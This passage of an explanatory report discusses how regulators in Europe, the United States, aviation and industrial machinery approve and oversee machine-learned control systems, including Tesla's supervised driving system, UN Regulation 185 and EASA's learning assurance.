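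A camera can show that the driver is looking at the road, but not that they would notice a steering error and correct it before the car left its lane. Engineers could test this directly by introducing steering errors on a track and measuring how far the car strays before ordinary drivers correct it. RDW may have done such tests, but it hasn't published any results.

Traficom says that FSD Supervised often makes safer decisions than a human and reacts faster in many situations. But it is concerned about whether drivers can deal with the remaining errors on Finnish roads, which can be icy and have bends and hills that may hide oncoming traffic while the car is overtaking.

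Other authorities and Tesla also discussed a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla argued that a car travelling strictly at the limit could disrupt faster traffic, and that the driver needed some freedom when the system misread a sign. Traficom pointed out that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

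The change makes a large difference where the limit is 80 km/h:

| Margin | Highest speed | Braking distance at 8 metres per second squared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 km/h | 31 metres |
| 10% | 88 km/h | 37 metres |
| 50% | 120 km/h | 69 metres |

Regulators can discuss a limit like this without understanding the network, because anyone can state it as a number and test it. They have no similar setting to adjust if the network is bad at judging when to overtake.

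In Europe, Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW approved the new name for the car's display and manual. The old name could suggest that the car drives itself, when the system relies on the driver's attention.

### The European vote

The Dutch approval is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands and in countries that choose to recognise it. Eleven other EU countries had done so by December. The European Commission needs the support of a committee of member states to make the approval valid throughout the EU.

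That vote hasn't happened yet. Traficom had expected it in October, but the committee held two meetings without voting. The Commission then moved a meeting planned for 1 December to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote at that meeting as possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Even if all 12 countries that now allow the system voted for it, Tesla would need at least three more.

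The committee's vote also affects other manufacturers. Traficom explains that if the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then adapt the ordinary rules to hands-off, end-to-end driving assistance. This would take about two years, and any manufacturer could then use the adapted rules.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company can send a retrained network to its customers' cars without asking NHTSA first. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

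NHTSA has opened several investigations into Tesla's software. One began in October 2024, after four crashes involving cars using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, poor visibility is a possible triggering condition, so the hazard could occur even with every component working as designed. NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

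Driver monitoring has also long been a concern. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers using Autopilot, its older assistance system, and a few months later NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. In September 2026, a congressman asked the agency whether Tesla's monitoring works, after 43 drivers had been filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). Such videos show that the monitoring sometimes fails in American cars, though not how common sleeping drivers are.

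US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026, a monthly record, four of them fatal. A rising count may partly reflect more cars using the systems, and it doesn't show that the software caused the crashes. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the count without the distance driven.

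The public reports can also omit the most useful details. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the explanations. A car can stop on a motorway without exceeding any limit on steering or braking, so a simple limiter wouldn't necessarily prevent such a stop.

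RDW warns against applying American results to Europe because the software versions and their functions differ. This is a fair objection to comparing crash rates, but a less convincing reason to ignore the American crashes, which show what kinds of mistake an authority should test for.

European authorities can demand tests and changes before a product reaches the public, but they may approve a product with a rare fault that their tests missed. American regulators can learn from a much larger fleet, but only after the public has been exposed to the faults. A learned controller needs both kinds of check because its mistakes are hard to predict and each new version can make different ones.

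### UN Regulation 185

Regulation 171 relies on a driver, so it can't cover a car in which no one has to watch the road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for automated driving systems, now numbered 185. It covers Level 3 and above (Inside Global Tech, 2026) and applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

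Following the June vote, Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, starts a six-month period for objections. A UN official also gave AFP a January date, CTV News reported, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a waiting time of about a month.

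Older vehicle rules often specify a test and a pass mark. Japan's representative told the forum that Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reporting than on fixed tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer has four main duties:

| Requirement | What it might involve for a robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | Auditors check how the company decides that a retrained network is ready for release |
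| Safety case | The company argues, with evidence, that the car can handle pedestrians at night |
| Credible tests | Engineers test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads |
| Monitoring in service | The company records and reports dangerous events after release |

The illustrative examples in the right-hand column show why this approach suits learned controllers better than a fixed test would. If every car had to brake for the same dummy on the same track, developers could train a network to do well on that test without making it safer elsewhere. With a safety case, an assessor can ask why the company chose its tests and what they leave out.

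The disadvantage of relying on a safety case is that two authorities could judge it differently. A car that stops 2 metres short of a dummy has clearly passed a braking test, but assessors may disagree about whether simulations with 10,000 pedestrians are enough evidence.

Simulated tests count only if the manufacturer can show that the simulation is credible. Suppose a simulated car stops in 30 metres on a wet road, while the real one needs 36. The simulation would show the car stopping in time for a pedestrian 33 metres away, whom the real car would hit. Engineers have to compare the simulator with physical tests before they use it for situations too dangerous or too numerous to try on the road. For a network that uses cameras, they also have to check that it responds to artificial images as it does to real ones.

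### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving, 2026). This is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the current mix of drivers. Without a crash rate for careful drivers, a manufacturer can't show that its system meets the standard just by comparing crash rates.

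A regulator can compare the software's behaviour with a skilled driver's in particular situations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of how a skilled driver responds when another vehicle cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when a vehicle cuts in ahead at 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second, so it shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes. Braking to the other vehicle's speed closes it by another 2 metres, or slightly more because brakes don't reach full force at once. The model driver could avoid a crash if the vehicle cut in 15 metres ahead, but not if it cut in 5 metres ahead. An automated car that crashed at 15 metres would therefore have done worse than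 the model driver.

The regulation's benchmark gives engineers a definite answer for cut-ins, which they can describe with a few distances and speeds. It would be much harder to model how a careful driver behaves around a child who might be about to chase a ball. The benchmark is reasonable, but it leaves much of the specification problem unsolved.

In May 2026, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed adding animals to the draft's definition of other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a car might encounter, and they postponed the decision.

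### Whether the rules should treat networks differently

The UN's experts are already discussing changes for learned controllers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a paper on end-to-end systems that Japan submitted in October 2026. Japan points to their flexibility in traffic and lower dependence on detailed maps, but is concerned that people can't see how the systems reach a decision, may be unable to reproduce their behaviour, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. It wants the group to identify the problems first and then consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

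The Netherlands has presented a different idea, in which manufacturers would add an "AI management system" to their existing management of safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The system would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and would be consistent with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Authorities would check the manufacturer's process, so they wouldn't need a special test for each AI product or a new approval for each model update.

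The Dutch idea would appeal to a company that retrains every month, since an authority that took 18 months to assess one version couldn't repeat the whole assessment for each new one. But auditing the company's procedures wouldn't by itself reveal a problem like the one Terrosi and colleagues found, in which training the network further made an unchanged monitor less effective. The idea seems workable only if the process requires the company to test each new version together with its safeguards, and the authority can inspect the results and stop a release.

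Britain and its vehicle agency have considered letting a supplier get approval for an automated driving system as a separate unit, which carmakers could then install in different vehicles. This would avoid repeated assessments. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible after a crash. The same system might also behave differently in a heavy van and a small car, so Britain's paper suggests still doing some validation in the actual vehicle.

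Britain also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions don't correspond to any requirement. The experts have drafted a guidance document to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), about two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

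Reporting after release may be the most useful part of approval for learned controllers. The European Commission used American driving data, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to test measurements that might warn of danger before enough crashes occur to reveal it. The best measurement, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, indicated more danger in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). A company could compare such measurements before and after each update, although they would miss dangers that don't involve following too closely.

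The United States supported the new rules but doesn't use type approval. A parallel document, Global Technical Regulation 26, is meant for countries with other systems. The US representative said in January that her government would publish the draft for public comment. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on topics such as safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so American manufacturers won't have a final version soon.

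### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators are closer to assessing the trained network itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. It is meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the network will perform well on inputs that weren't in its training data.

A network might, for example, find a runway in camera images to help a pilot land. Its developers first define the conditions in which it should work, then collect data that represents them. They train the network and test it on separate images. After converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, they test it again, because the conversion may change its output. EASA draws this process as a W instead of the usual V because the developers verify the network once after training and again after installation.

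EASA also sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them as part of a team, and Level 3 acts much more independently. A system that only highlights the runway on a screen is easier to approve than one that lands the aircraft. As in cars, the evidence required depends partly on how much a person can still do to correct an error or limit its effects.

EASA set out this approach in a concept paper. The second issue, published in 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a third issue to extend the guidance to more independent systems and other kinds of learning. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn much of the guidance into formal specifications for trustworthy AI, with comments due by February 2026.

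The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have worked on a document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The document is meant to give developers of machine-learned aircraft systems a process that regulators can accept, much as DO-178C does for ordinary software. Its first edition concentrates on networks whose weights stay fixed in service, so that an aircraft does not change its own behaviour after approval.

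Under this approach, the network's developers have to justify its training as well as the finished system's behaviour, which is more than Regulation 185 appears to require. That suits aviation, where crashes are too rare for a service record to reveal problems quickly.

### Outside checks for industrial machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, comes closest to defining a legal category for learned safety software. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same rule covers such systems when built into a machine.

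The network's function therefore matters more than its presence in the machine. A robot arm might use a network to pick boxes off a conveyor. If a conventional light barrier stops the arm whenever someone comes near, the network has no safety function, and this rule doesn't require an outside body to assess it. If a camera and a learned person-detector replace the light barrier, the detector determines whether the arm stops, and the rule may apply. Carmakers make a similar distinction when they put a safety-rated monitor behind a QM network.

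The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A person-detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one with frozen weights does. A manufacturer could argue that it doesn't, because its behaviour no longer changes once the machine is sold. The opposing argument is that its behaviour still came from training, so it is just as hard for an assessor to check.

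The second reading makes more sense for safety. A frozen detector can't get worse through further learning, but it could still miss a worker in unfamiliar clothing, and outside assessment would help with that error at least as much as with a change in the weights. But the wording gives manufacturers some grounds for the first reading, which would exempt many learned safety components from compulsory outside assessment.
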